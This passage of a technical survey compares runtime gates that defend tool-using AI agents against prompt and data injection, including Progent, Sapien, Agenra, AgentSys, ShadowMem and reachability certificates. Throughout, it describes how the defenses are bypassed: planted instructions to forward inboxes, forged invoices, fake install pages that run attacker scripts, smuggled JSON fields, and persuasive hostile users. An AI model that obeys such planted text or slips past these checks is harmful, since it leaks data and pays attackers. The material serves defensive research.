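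They state a theorem that if σ is correctly implemented and every action passes through this gate, nothing the model writes can cause a denied or unlisted action to run. They call this "an authorization guarantee, not a behavioral guarantee". An agent with permission to email customers can still promise one of them a refund that the company does not owe. It can also abandon its task because it read a planted instruction to stop, and blocking calls cannot prevent that.

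The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, so its practical value depends on whether the rules deny the right calls. Bhattarai and Vu report no measurements of their own, but they propose targets for a working system: no forbidden calls executed, fewer than 5% of legitimate calls blocked, less than a 10% drop in completed tasks, and a median decision time under 50 milliseconds.

### Rules about one call and rules about history

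Suppose a company wants to stop its agent from leaking customer records by email. It could write either of these rules:

- `forbid send_email if outside(recipient)`
- `forbid send_email if outside(recipient) and already_called(read_customer)`

The gate can apply the first rule by checking only the proposed call. The second rule allows outside email until the agent reads a customer record. This makes it more useful for an agent that also writes to suppliers, but the gate has to keep a record of what happened earlier in the run.

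In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, used a similar rule, no sending after reading a file, to show how little memory this can take. The monitor is an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. The company's second rule needs two states:

| State | Agent reads a customer record | Agent emails an outsider | Any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record read | Allow and switch to "record read" | Allow | Allow |
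| Record read | Allow | Block | Allow |

The second state lasts for the rest of the run, whereas Praetor's learned graph covers only the last few calls. Hand-written rules can also cover too little history. Bhattarai and Vu suggest denying access to confidential data if the agent's most recent input is untrusted, unless the user confirms. If this rule were applied literally, reading one trusted file would lift the ban while the attacker's text was still in the context.

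Schneider also proved that such monitors, which only watch a run, can enforce a rule only if every violation becomes certain at some definite step. They can enforce "no outside email after reading a record," which the agent breaks at the step where it sends the email, but not "no email reveals a record." Whether an email reveals a record depends on whether the agent would have written something different if the record had been different, and the monitor sees only one run.

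The history rule therefore only approximates what the company wants. It blocks a harmless lunch order to an outside caterer if the agent has looked up a customer first. It also leaves other routes open, such as posting the record on a website, unless someone writes rules for those too.

Schneider's monitors terminate a program that is about to break a rule. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker) extended the theory to monitors that can suppress individual actions or insert new ones. Gates for agents usually suppress a forbidden call and return an error, so the agent can try another way to finish the task.

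How often a policy needs rules about order depends on the work. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) analyzed the written policies for three simulated customer-service desks. Ordered steps made up 54.0% of the requirements in telecom, 4.7% for an airline and 3.6% in retail. Most of the other procedural requirements were prerequisites, such as identifying the customer, which a gate can often check when the agent proposes a change to an account. Telecom troubleshooting follows a sequence of diagnosis, instruction and verification that may not change the account, so a gate that checks only account changes would miss a skipped step.

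Kang and colleagues use a verifier, a language model that tracks the conversation on a workflow graph and gives the agent its next step. With GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, the average share of tasks completed correctly in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62%. But the system doesn't guarantee authorization, because it removes only the first unauthorized change after each user message. An agent that immediately repeats the call can get it through.

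### How Progent changes its rules during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate that applies rules to single tool calls and lets a language model rewrite those rules as the task proceeds. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions, for example `allow send_slack_msg when to == "alice"`. The conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a text pattern. The gate checks "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that no rule covers. Each rule also has a fallback for blocked calls, which can return an error message (the default), stop the agent or ask the user.

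An organization, a developer or a user can write fixed rules that apply to every task. Writing separate rules for every possible request would take too much work, so a model handles those:

1. The model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes an initial policy. It has not yet seen any untrusted text.
2. After each call, the model decides whether the policy might need to change. It sees the call but not the result, so planted text cannot influence this decision directly.
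3. If a change might be needed, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
4. A solver, which is a program that determines whether logical conditions can all hold at once, looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would block. If there is none, the new policy takes effect. Otherwise it needs approval.

If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, an automatic update from P to P′ must satisfy

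A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink between approvals. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail to Slack, so the model proposes adding three tools, which requires approval. Once the agent finds that the user's Slack name is `alice`, the model limits messages to that name, which takes effect automatically. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If the model follows it and proposes adding `send_email`, the solver detects the expansion and the approver can reject it.

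The solver does not check whether a restriction is sensible. If an attacker had changed the profile that contains the user's Slack name, the model might have restricted messages to the attacker's name. That would add no permission, because the previous policy already allowed messages to anyone, but it would make the attacker the only permitted recipient.

Progent's rules also cannot refer to earlier calls. To enforce the company's ban on outside email after reading customer records, the model that updates the rules would have to detect that the agent had read the records and withdraw its permission to send outside email. The solver would accept that change, but the model might not propose it.

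### What Progent's results measure

Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the policies. On Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. On AgentDojo, they tried several ways of handling updates:

| Setting on AgentDojo | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defense | 39.9% |
| Initial policy, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
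| Human review of the initial policy and every expansion | 0% |

The initial policy accounts for most of the improvement. Shi and colleagues use the 1.0% as their main result because automatic approval represents the least careful user. With automatic approval, monotonic confinement sets no limit, because the model can obtain any permission it proposes. The 1.0% is therefore evidence that GPT-4o usually wrote good rules, but it doesn't test the guarantee that monotonic confinement provides.

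The 0% also depends on a capable reviewer. In the experiment, the reviewer would not allow `send_money` without a limit on the recipient and would reject any malicious address, which an ordinary user may not recognize. But only 6% of updates needed approval, so careful review would not require constant attention.

Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks designed to corrupt the policy updates, including a planted instruction to allow all tools. Even with automatic approval, these raised the attack success rate only slightly. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, the rate was 6.8% without Progent and 0.5% with it. Shi and colleagues developed Progent and ran all of these tests themselves.

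Most of the failures on Agent Security Bench involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. Hand-written rules reduced the attack success rate on that benchmark to 0%, because the people who wrote them knew which tools to trust. On AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues excluded two attacks that steer a travel agent towards a different legitimate hotel. These are within-profile attacks, and the researchers acknowledge that Progent cannot stop an attacker who needs only the permissions the task requires.

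### Sapien writes the history rules before work begins

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, avoid most updates by having a model write a policy that already covers what the agent might learn. The model sees only the user's request and the tools' documentation. For "refund the person who sent me money last week", a simplified version of the policy might be:

`list_transactions @t . send_money(recipient and amount match an entry in t)`

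The dot means "then", and `@t` saves the result of the first call. The agent must read the transactions before it can send money, and it can send a person only an amount that person paid. The rule has to check the amount and recipient together, because otherwise someone who had sent one dollar could receive a refund of another person's thousand dollars.

The notation extends regular expressions. A policy can offer a choice between calls, allow repetition, or let two subtasks run in parallel while keeping the order within each. Sapien converts the policy into an automaton like Schneider's, but keeps the saved results along with the current state. When it blocks a call, it reports the failed condition to the agent.

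Sapien can add rules for tasks that the model cannot know in advance. If the user asks the agent to do the tasks on a web page, the policy allows the agent to fetch that page and leaves a gap after that step for more rules. Once the page arrives, the model writes rules for the listed tasks and Sapien inserts them into the gap. An and colleagues' system refuses such requests. Sapien treats the page as part of the user's request, so an attacker who can edit the page can obtain new permissions.

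The other feature is a yes-or-no question put to a language model, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. This breaks the rule against models inside the gate, but a wrong "yes" removes only one extra restriction. The ordinary checks on tools, order and arguments still apply.

Tiffany and colleagues did not measure how often planted text fooled an agent. They assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They also assumed that every yes-or-no check passed and that any gap filled from the attacker's text allowed everything. The comparison is with a list of permitted tools that a model wrote for each task:

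| Test | Attacks blocked by the tool list | Attacks blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon sample, 40 attacks, four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

The models tested were Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Most AgentDojo attacks need a tool that the user's task does not, so even a plain list of allowed tools stops them. Toolathlon is a benchmark of longer tasks that involve 32 applications. Tiffany and colleagues designed attacks for it that misuse the task's own tools, and the list performed much worse against these. Because the list checks neither the order of calls nor their arguments, the test does not show how much each check contributes to Sapien's advantage.

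None of these figures is formally proven. One automated check handled attacks that needed a forbidden tool, another replayed known attacks, and an adversarial agent searched for attacks that would get through. The researchers judged the remaining cases by hand. Sapien's test is much harsher than Progent's, so its 5–7% of unblocked attacks on AgentDojo is not comparable with Progent's 1.0%.

More than 80% of the unblocked attacks on each benchmark depended on the meaning of text, such as a false statement in a file that the agent was supposed to write. On AgentDojo, 36% of the unblocked attacks aimed to make the agent output one particular sentence. Outputting a sentence involves no tool call, so a gate cannot prevent it.

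Sapien had little effect on how many tasks the agents completed. On AgentDojo, they completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than without a policy. On the Toolathlon sample, the four models together completed 43 of 80 attempts with Sapien and 45 without it. Some failures came from wrong guesses about the data. One policy required "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed "London Luxury".

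The overhead is mainly time. An ordinary check takes less than a millisecond, but writing a policy took 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, depending on the model. An average AgentDojo task took 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien and 12 to 62 seconds without a policy. On the longer Toolathlon tasks, Sapien raised the average from 548 to 679 seconds.

### Agenra and the effects of changing a rule

Developers also revise their policies between tasks, and a change that looks more permissive can break legitimate work. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, give the example of a task that may delete files A and B once each. The policy has two permissions, and the gate uses the first one that fits:

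- delete B, once
- delete A, once

Suppose an agent has two single-use permissions, the first to delete file B and the second to delete file A, so it can delete A and then B. A developer then extends the first permission to cover either file. Deleting A now uses up that permission, and the remaining one covers only A, so the agent can no longer delete B next. It can also delete A twice, which the task forbids. Testing each call separately would not reveal either problem.

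Agenra is a policy language for rules of this kind. A developer declares what each tool does, how many times the agent may use a permission, and which directory lookup supplies a recipient's address. Other rules restrict which operation may produce an argument, or require a review between reading a document and sending it. Both the user's permissions and a separate set for the application must allow each action. A failed call still counts towards its limit, so an attacker cannot gain extra attempts by causing errors.

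The part that decides on calls is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs about the code. The paper proves several properties:

- An agent cannot exceed the limit on any permission.
- If a rule requires a particular operation to have produced an argument, the gate accepts only arguments that meet the rule's formal definition.
- If a proposed revision passes Agenra's check, every sequence of calls that worked under the old policy still works under the new one.

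The third proof assumes that calls run one at a time and that outside services respond the same way under both policies. All the proofs rely on unverified Python to translate the policy and run the tools, and on accurate descriptions of what the tools do. The boundary between the agent and the gate also depends on the agent being unable to run arbitrary Python inside the same process.

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues tested the revision check on 51 changes they wrote themselves. It approved all 21 that preserved existing work and none of the 30 that broke something. It also approved a real change by the developers of Dyad, an open-source app builder, which raised the limit on free messages from five to ten. These results do not show how often the check would succeed on real revisions, because the researchers wrote nearly all of the examples.

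A revision can keep all old work running and still be unsafe. In the paper's main example, an agent may send a public summary of a private report to Alice once. Raising the limit to two keeps every old sequence working, so the revision passes, but it also permits a second email. Agenra has a separate search for forbidden sequences, but it slows down quickly as the sequences get longer. On this small example, searching sequences of up to six events took about 0.8 seconds, and searching those of up to eight took 154 seconds.

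The same example shows what a verified gate can miss. The original policy required the email to contain only data labeled public, but did not require it to contain the summary. When the researchers replayed calls from their agent trials, the gate allowed five emails with other public text. A simple hand-written guard for the same task blocked them. A new rule about the source of the email's text stopped all five, but an agent could still run an attacker's text through the summary tool and send the result until the researchers added another rule.

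The trials also show that a guard can block a leak without helping the agent finish its task. Without a guard, an agent based on the open-weight model Qwen sent the private report in 15 of 20 attacks, and with Agenra it never did. The agent completed all five tasks when there were no attacks, but only 5 of 20 under attack, with or without a guard. In other trials, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on GitHub tasks, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so a guard could not improve security.

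### Hand-written or generated rules

People who write rules by hand can use knowledge that a request doesn't contain, such as which of two similar tools is trustworthy, and can review the rules before any attack. But the email example shows that even specialists working on a single task can omit a necessary rule, and a verified gate will enforce the incomplete policy. A general assistant would need such rules for every kind of request. If people write one broad policy instead, it has to allow `send_money` for every task because some tasks need it.

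Generated rules fit the request and require no human labor, but users then have to trust the language model that writes them. Bhattarai and Vu want the trusted components to contain no language model. Progent's checks on individual calls and most of Sapien's use none. But the theorem guarantees only that the gate follows its rules, and in this case a model wrote the rules. One generated policy in the Sapien tests had the wrong name for a parameter, which left the real parameter unrestricted. Simply comparing the policy with the tool's description would have caught that mistake, but no such comparison can detect a rule based on a misunderstanding of what the user wanted.

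What the model reads while writing the rules matters more than whether a model writes them. Sapien's first policy comes from the user's request, so an attacker cannot influence it. Progent updates its rules using tool results, which may contain text planted by an attacker. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that such updates may loosen Progent's restrictions by accident. The solver in Progent's current version detects every loosening, but someone still has to decide whether to approve it.

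Sapien faces the same problem when it fills a gap from a web page. Its gate also executes Python conditions that the model wrote, so conditions based on an attacker's page could compromise the gate itself unless they run in isolation.

For an agent that handles many kinds of requests, it is probably best to combine a few hand-written prohibitions with rules generated for each task. People can review a short list of prohibitions, such as a ban on emailing outsiders after reading customer records, and a mistake in a generated rule cannot override them.

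Progent checks its fixed rules first and uses the generated ones only where the fixed rules don't decide. Shi and colleagues write that the combined policy never allows more than the fixed rules do, but their algorithm does not ensure this, because a generated rule can allow a tool that no fixed rule mentions. A fixed "allow" also prevents the generated rules from imposing a tighter limit. Running two separate gates in series avoids both problems, because, as Schneider showed, monitors used together enforce all of their policies. The hand-written gate can then allow everything except a short list of prohibitions, while the generated gate allows only what the task needs.

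## Recording the agent's place in its task, as a shadow stack does

A rule that depends on earlier calls works only if the gate keeps a record of the run that the model cannot change. A shadow stack is such a record, holding only the return address of each unfinished function. An agent has no return addresses, but planted text can change what it does next, so an agent's version of a shadow stack would have to protect the information that determines the next step.

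Researchers have built three kinds of record that could partly track an agent's place in its task. A pointer into a plan, kept outside the model's context, shows which step comes next. A delegation record shows which agent gave a subtask to which other agent, and with what authority. A return format, declared before the agent sees a tool's output, limits what can come back. ShadowMem appears to be the only published agent defense explicitly inspired by the shadow stack, but it instead keeps a language model's notes on suspicious events.

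### A plan pointer outside the conversation

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Compile, Then Page*, built a call stack for customer-service agents. Such agents usually receive a company's whole procedure as text. Yu and colleagues' compiler turns a machine-readable version of the procedure into a program, with one function for each customer goal and a subroutine for each check. A credit card application, for example, calls a subroutine that verifies the customer's username:

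1. The software saves the application's current line and variables on a stack outside the conversation.
2. It shows the model only the subroutine's instructions. On banking tasks, the model sees about 570 characters at a time, compared with about 10,000 for the full procedure.
3. The model makes the check and reports the result with its evidence.
4. The software removes the subroutine from the stack and resumes the application at the next line.

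Planted text cannot overwrite this stack directly, but the stack protects less than a shadow stack does. A processor saves and compares return addresses automatically, while this stack relies on the model to report each call and return. A model misled by planted text could report a check it never made. The log would show that the evidence was missing, but the software would still run the calls that followed. Yu and colleagues chose not to block such calls because customers change their minds and evidence can arrive in several valid orders.

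Yu and colleagues tested the design on 125 banking tasks without attackers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash handled 70.4% correctly with the official text, 86.4% with the compiled program as text, and 92.8% with the stack. With GPT-4o-mini, adding the stack lowered the rate from 75.2% to 48.8%. They attribute the difference between the models to how reliably each one keeps track of its state without prompting.

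A security gate would itself have to advance the pointer to the current step and block any call that doesn't match that step. With a fixed plan, ordinary code can do both. The pointer then identifies the exact tool that comes next, which makes it the closest thing an agent has to a return address.

### Authority passed down a chain of agents

Some agents hand subtasks to other agents, which may delegate further. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes a gate that records this chain, starting with the user, and limits the authority of each agent in it. An agent's scope is S = (R, A, D, X), where R is the set of resources it may use, A the types of action it may take, D the classes of data it may handle, and X the pairs of actions that it may not combine. When an agent with scope S₁ delegates to an agent whose role has scope S₂, the new scope is

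S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Suppose an assistant may read customer records and send email, and it delegates to a research agent whose role allows reading customer records and browsing the web. The research agent may then only read customer records, because that is the only action allowed by both its role and the assistant's permissions. Any ban on combining actions also passes down the chain of delegation, and no agent can remove it.

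The gate also sets budgets for things such as irreversible actions and the number of delegations. A new agent inherits the amount already used, so an attacker cannot get a fresh budget by starting another agent. Muruaga proves that the resources a compromised agent can reach never increase from one delegation to the next, although they may stay the same. The software behaved as expected in all 99 test chains of two to eight delegations.

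The same research agent can therefore have different authority depending on which agent called it, much as a shadow stack distinguishes `login` from `admin_console` when both call `read_line`. But the chain does not record which step the calling agent had reached, so it limits the damage without ensuring that work resumes in the right place.

### A return format declared in advance

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, protect the calling agent's context. Their system, AgentSys, handles a tool call as follows:

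1. The main agent chooses a tool and declares what it wants back, such as a name and an email address, both as text. It has not yet seen any output.
2. The tool runs, and its output goes to a short-lived worker. This is a model with a fresh context that contains neither the user's request nor the main conversation.
3. The worker extracts the requested values and returns them as JSON, a standard format for structured data.
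4. Ordinary code rejects anything that is not a valid JSON object. The main agent receives the rest, and the software discards the worker's context.

The worker resembles Willison's quarantined model, but it can call further tools, each with its own worker. Before a worker makes a call that could change something, a language model called the validator compares the call with the user's request. The validator receives the earlier calls but not their results. If it rejects the call, another model step, the sanitizer, deletes text that looks like instructions, and the worker tries again.

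The table shows results with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo.

| Version | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 63.5% | 30.7% |
| Separate workers only | 56.1% | 2.2% |
| Validator and sanitizer only | 62.5% | 8.6% |
| Full AgentSys | 64.4% | 0.8% |

Separate workers stop most of the attacks by keeping raw tool output out of the main agent's context, where an early injection has more chances to work. In tasks with four tool calls and no defense, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the injection entered with the first result and 5.9% when it entered with the third. AgentSys used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

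The code checks that the worker returned valid JSON, but not that the JSON has the declared fields and types. Wen and colleagues exploited this by planting instructions for the worker to add an extra field, and the attack success rate rose to 1.4%. An automated attack that repeatedly revised its planted text succeeded 2.1% of the time overall and 6.9% of the time on banking tasks.

A stricter check would still miss some attacks, because a text field can contain "Alice" followed by an instruction. If the main agent follows that instruction, AgentSys has no further check, because the validator does not examine the main agent's calls.

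### Windows, stacks and flags

An agent's place in its task does not always show what it has already done. Suppose a support agent's graph comes from two recorded runs:

- `read_ticket`, `search_docs`, `search_docs`, `search_docs`, `send_email`
- `read_db`, `search_docs`, `search_docs`, `search_docs`, `close_ticket`

The gate decides whether to allow each call by checking the three calls before it. After three searches, the two runs look the same, so the gate allows either `send_email` or `close_ticket`. An attacker can therefore make the agent read the customer database, search the manuals three times and email the data to an outsider. The table compares three kinds of record just before each call. The stack lists unfinished tasks, and the flag turns on when the agent reads customer data and stays on.

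| Next call | Window of three calls | Stack of unfinished tasks | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_db` | Empty | Answer ticket, look up customer | Off |
| `search_docs` | `read_db` | Answer ticket | On |
| `search_docs` | `read_db`, one search | Answer ticket | On |
| `search_docs` | `read_db`, two searches | Answer ticket | On |
| `send_email` | Three searches | Answer ticket | On |

By the time the agent proposes the email, only the flag still records the database read. A longer window would catch this attack. Praetor's default window covers four calls, but it would have the same gap if both recorded runs included four searches. A longer window also makes the gate block more legitimate work.

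A stack keeps an entry for an unfinished task, no matter how many calls the agent makes within it. If the agent tried to send the email during the customer lookup, the stack would show that the lookup was still unfinished. The lookup's entry disappears when the lookup ends.

Java and Microsoft's .NET had the same problem when they used the stack to decide what a piece of code was allowed to do. *Access Control based on Execution History* (Abadi and Fournet, 2003) describes a program A that calls B, waits for B to return, and then calls C. When C runs, B is no longer on the stack, but it may have left behind a harmful value that C will use. The paper's remedy is a variable that holds the program's current rights. Whenever a piece of code runs, any rights it lacks are removed from the variable, and they stay removed after it returns unless other code explicitly restores them.

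History-based checks of this kind are safe but may block authorized code, as Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann noted in 2007. Similarly, a rule against outside email after a customer lookup stops an agent from emailing a harmless lunch order.

Clearing the flag when the lookup ends would be unsafe if the customer's data were still in the model's context. But a short-lived worker could do the lookup and return only a yes or no. Very little data would then reach the main agent, so a designer could reasonably use the stack and the flag together, letting the flag expire when the worker finishes.

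Muruaga's gate uses the equivalent of flags alongside its chain of delegation. It records every type of action taken during a session and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden pair, such as reading confidential data and sending a message outside the company. It can also forbid longer ordered sequences, however many harmless calls come in between. Agenra, by Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, similarly limits repeated use with counts that the agent cannot reset.

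Muruaga tested the gate by inserting a harmful call after the first legitimate one in 609 AgentDojo cases, so the results did not depend on whether a model resisted the attack. The gate reduced the success rate of data theft from between 75% and 100%, depending on the setting and the tool, to zero. Success rates fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive actions and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, such as creating false calendar entries. Of the 18 attacks that still worked, 14 used a type of action that the user's task also needed, and the other four used a pair missing from the forbidden list.

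Missing pairs can matter much more than that. On InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions, the gate blocked all 544 attempts at data theft. When Muruaga deleted one forbidden pair, 39.9% of those attempts succeeded. Even with the complete list of forbidden pairs, 60.4% of the benchmark's attacks that needed only one harmful call succeeded.

The gate also allows a banned pair of actions if the session's declared purpose explicitly allows both, so an attacker could combine them in that session. Because the history covers only one session, an attacker can also read data in one session and send it in the next.

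The gate made a decision in about 0.05 milliseconds. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it reduced the share of completed tasks by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when Muruaga simulated a person approving calls.

### Safety certificates built from flags

With enough flags, a gate can estimate the risk of a whole task. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) describes an agent's situation by a few yes-or-no facts. For an agent that manages files, these are whether it is in a protected directory, can write files, has confirmation for a change, and has issued a destructive call. The last is a permanent flag. Each combination of answers is a state, and the gate has a list of the calls it permits in each one. It always permits the agent to stop and hand control to a person.

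The certificate is an upper limit on the probability that the agent causes irreversible harm within a fixed number of calls. Software estimates from logs how each call changes the state, with a margin for error. If V_k(s) is the greatest possible risk over the next k calls from a state s in which nothing harmful has happened, then

V_k(s) = max_{a ∈ D(s)} max_{q ∈ C(s,a)} Σ_{s′} q(s′) V_{k−1}(s′)

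Here D(s) is the set of permitted calls, s′ is a possible next state, and C(s,a) is the set of outcome probabilities for call a that are consistent with the logs. V is 1 once harm has occurred and 0 once the agent has stopped. The formula gives the risk for an agent that always makes the most dangerous permitted call, so the limit also holds for an agent under an attacker's control and for any new model behind the same gate. If the risk from the starting state is too high, the software forbids more calls until the risk is low enough.

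The certificate depends on the flags capturing everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next. If h_t is the full history, s_t the state given by the flags and a_t the next call, the assumption is

P(s_{t+1} | h_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

In the support example, suppose the customer-data flag switches on only after `read_db`, but `search_docs` sometimes returns an old ticket with a customer's details. The flag does not record this, so the next email could leak data even when the flag is off, and the certificate may be wrong.

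Baheri and Wei also calculate the effect of small violations. If the history can shift the next-state probabilities by a total of at most η, the limit over T calls rises by at most Tη/2. With ten calls and an η of 0.01, it rises by up to five percentage points, the entire risk budget in their file-system test.

For that test, Baheri and Wei built their gate from 4,000 logged runs of a scripted agent that never took either of the two harmful routes. A gate that treated unobserved events as impossible certified zero risk, but a simulated attacker then caused harm every time. Their gate treats unobserved events as uncertain, and it kept the attacker from causing harm while forbidding only 4.2% of the possible combinations of state and call.

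They then ran the scripted agent and six versions of small Qwen2.5 models behind the gate, with 150 runs each. In 39 of each agent's 150 runs, a file contained a planted instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. None of the 1,050 runs ended in harm. Without the gate, the most dangerous model caused harm in 84.7% of its runs. The 7-billion-parameter model, at its least random setting, completed 55.3% of its tasks with or without the gate.

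Baheri and Wei could test the central assumption only in part. Their test checks whether the next state still depends on the previous state once the current one is known. When they removed the confirmation flag, the test detected a problem in four of the seven situations with enough data. It cannot detect a missing fact that leaves no trace in the recorded states, and they write that it can show that a set of flags is inadequate, but never that it is sufficient. They also designed the sandbox, including its two harmful routes, so they knew which facts the flags had to cover. The designer of a general assistant would have to work that out for every kind of harm.

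### No exact value for "back to the user's task"

A gate can't check a return to the user's task as it would a return address, because the task has no exact value to compare. After reading an email, an agent that is summarizing an inbox might properly open another message, look up an unfamiliar term or write its answer. A pointer into a fixed plan can specify the next tool, but not always the right arguments. Without a plan, something has to judge whether each call serves the task. An agent that finishes the task may still have been hijacked, because it can do harm and then resume the task. Its final answer can also show no sign of the attack, as Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

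ShadowMem, described in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), leaves this judgment to a small language model trained for two roles. As a memory manager, the model updates a short set of notes before each call. The notes include the user's apparent intent and any warning signs. As a judge, the model reads the notes and the proposed call, then approves or rejects the call.

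Wang and colleagues explain that this is not equivalent to a shadow stack, because no exact test for malicious intent exists and because the agent's behavior still influences the notes, even though the agent cannot read or write them.

On AgentDojo's banking and messaging tasks with GPT-4o-mini, ShadowMem reduced the average success rate of five injection attacks from 49.3% to 0.7%. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 62.2% to 59.5%. The success rate of one attack, which spreads its instructions over several tool results, fell from 98.2% to zero. Without the training, the same small model stopped every attack but completed only 5.4% of ordinary tasks.

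Wang and colleagues also tested hostile users, who can give the agent instructions directly. ShadowMem reduced their success rate from 100% to 8.3%. The rate rose to 25% when the attacker could read the notes and the judge's reasons and used a stronger model to rewrite each request. The published rates in these comparisons are all multiples of 1/24, so the test probably used only 24 attacks, six of which succeeded in the hardest case.

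In one of the successful attacks, the user wanted to delete a confidential file and gave an innocent explanation for every fact that the memory manager would otherwise have noted as suspicious. Nothing in the run contradicted these explanations, so the memory manager wrote them into the notes and the judge approved the deletion.

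## Checking arguments and their sources when the sequence is allowed

A record of the run can show that a payment is the right next step, but not that the money is going to the right account. If an agent's task is to read an invoice and pay it, an attacker can leave both calls in place and change only the account number. CFI has the same weakness in ordinary programs, where researchers studied it years before tool-using language models existed.

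### Attacks that stay on the control-flow graph

CFI checks where a program jumps, but not the data it works on. *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* (Chong, 2025) reviews attacks that exploit this. In one example, every jump the program makes is legal. The FTP server wu-ftpd briefly takes on administrator rights and then returns to the rights of the logged-in user, whose ID number it keeps in memory. The attacker uses a memory error to change that number to 0, the administrator's ID. When the server makes its usual call to give up administrator rights, the call now contains a 0, so the server keeps them.

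Chong credits Chen and colleagues with first showing, in 2005, that such attacks can do as much damage as redirecting a program. Chen's team attacked common network servers by changing configuration settings, user identities, input that the program had already validated, and the yes-or-no values that determine, for example, whether to accept a login. In 2015, Carlini and colleagues described a general way to corrupt the arguments of powerful functions, such as `printf`, without violating a precise version of CFI.

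Hu and colleagues showed in 2016 that an attacker may be able to compute anything this way. Their method, data-oriented programming, needs a loop in the program and a memory error that the attacker can trigger on each pass. By changing the data each time, the attacker chooses which of the loop's ordinary instructions serve the attack. The method resembles ROP, except that the program stays within its control-flow graph.

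Ispoglou, AlBassam and colleagues (2018) explain in *Block Oriented Programming* that CFI still lets an attacker send a computed jump to any destination the graph allows and change the data that decides ordinary branches. A shadow stack restricts only returns, by giving each one a single valid destination, and does not protect the branch data.

The BOPC tool searches a program for a legal path that carries out an attacker's instructions. It assumes a bug that lets the attacker write any value anywhere in writable memory. The search is much harder than finding fragments for ROP because both the graph and the shadow stack must allow every step. BOPC still succeeded in 81% of its tests, which combined 13 attack programs with ten real applications.

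### An invoice with the wrong account number

Suppose a company's agent handles bills by calling `read_invoice` and then `send_payment`. An attacker emails a copy of a real supplier's invoice with a different account number, and the agent pays it. The sequence of calls is the same as for a genuine invoice. A learned graph contains the transition between the two calls, a fixed plan includes both, and a protected record of the task shows that payment comes next.

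This attack is easier than the one on wu-ftpd because it needs no bug. The agent's task includes copying account numbers from invoices that outsiders send, whereas wu-ftpd was never supposed to take its user ID from an outsider.

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, call this data injection and compare it with data-only attacks on programs. They distinguish it from prompt injection, in which the planted text contains instructions for the agent. The false invoice contains no instructions, so learning to ignore planted instructions does not help a model resist it. The low attack success rates of recent models are therefore little evidence that they resist data injection.

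Checking each argument separately isn't always enough either. The 2025 benchmark STAC shows that calls that look harmless individually can cause harm together.

### When one call contains a whole program

Checking the order of calls helps even less if the agent has a shell tool, which runs any command the model writes. A coding agent might call `run_shell` with `pytest tests/` to run a project's tests, but another call to the same tool could search the disk for passwords, compress them and upload them. A graph of tool names has one node for both calls. Coding agents often run several commands in a row, so that node probably has an arrow to itself, which would allow one call to follow the other.

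A shell tool also breaks the separation of code and data that a gate otherwise maintains outside the model, because the model writes the tool's argument as data and the tool then runs it as code.

A designer could use finer nodes, such as one for each command that the shell may start. This works for commands that do one simple thing, but test runners, build tools and language interpreters execute whatever is in the project's files. An agent could write a harmful script with `write_file` and then run `pytest tests/`, which would have a different effect even though the command is the same as before.

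Kim and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to find a program's installation instructions and follow them. The agent finds a fake project page with instructions to download and run an attacker's script. Searching the web and then using the shell is the right sequence for this request. To stop the attack, the gate has to check where the command came from or what it would do.

### How FIDES labels data

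The provenance of a value or decision is the record of which sources influenced it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses provenance to decide which calls to allow. Like SPA, FIDES uses information-flow control, which passes labels along with data and checks them before important calls.

FIDES uses two labels. One marks data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists the people who may read it. If an agent combines two texts x and y, the result is untrusted if either text was, and only people who could read both may read it:

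readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

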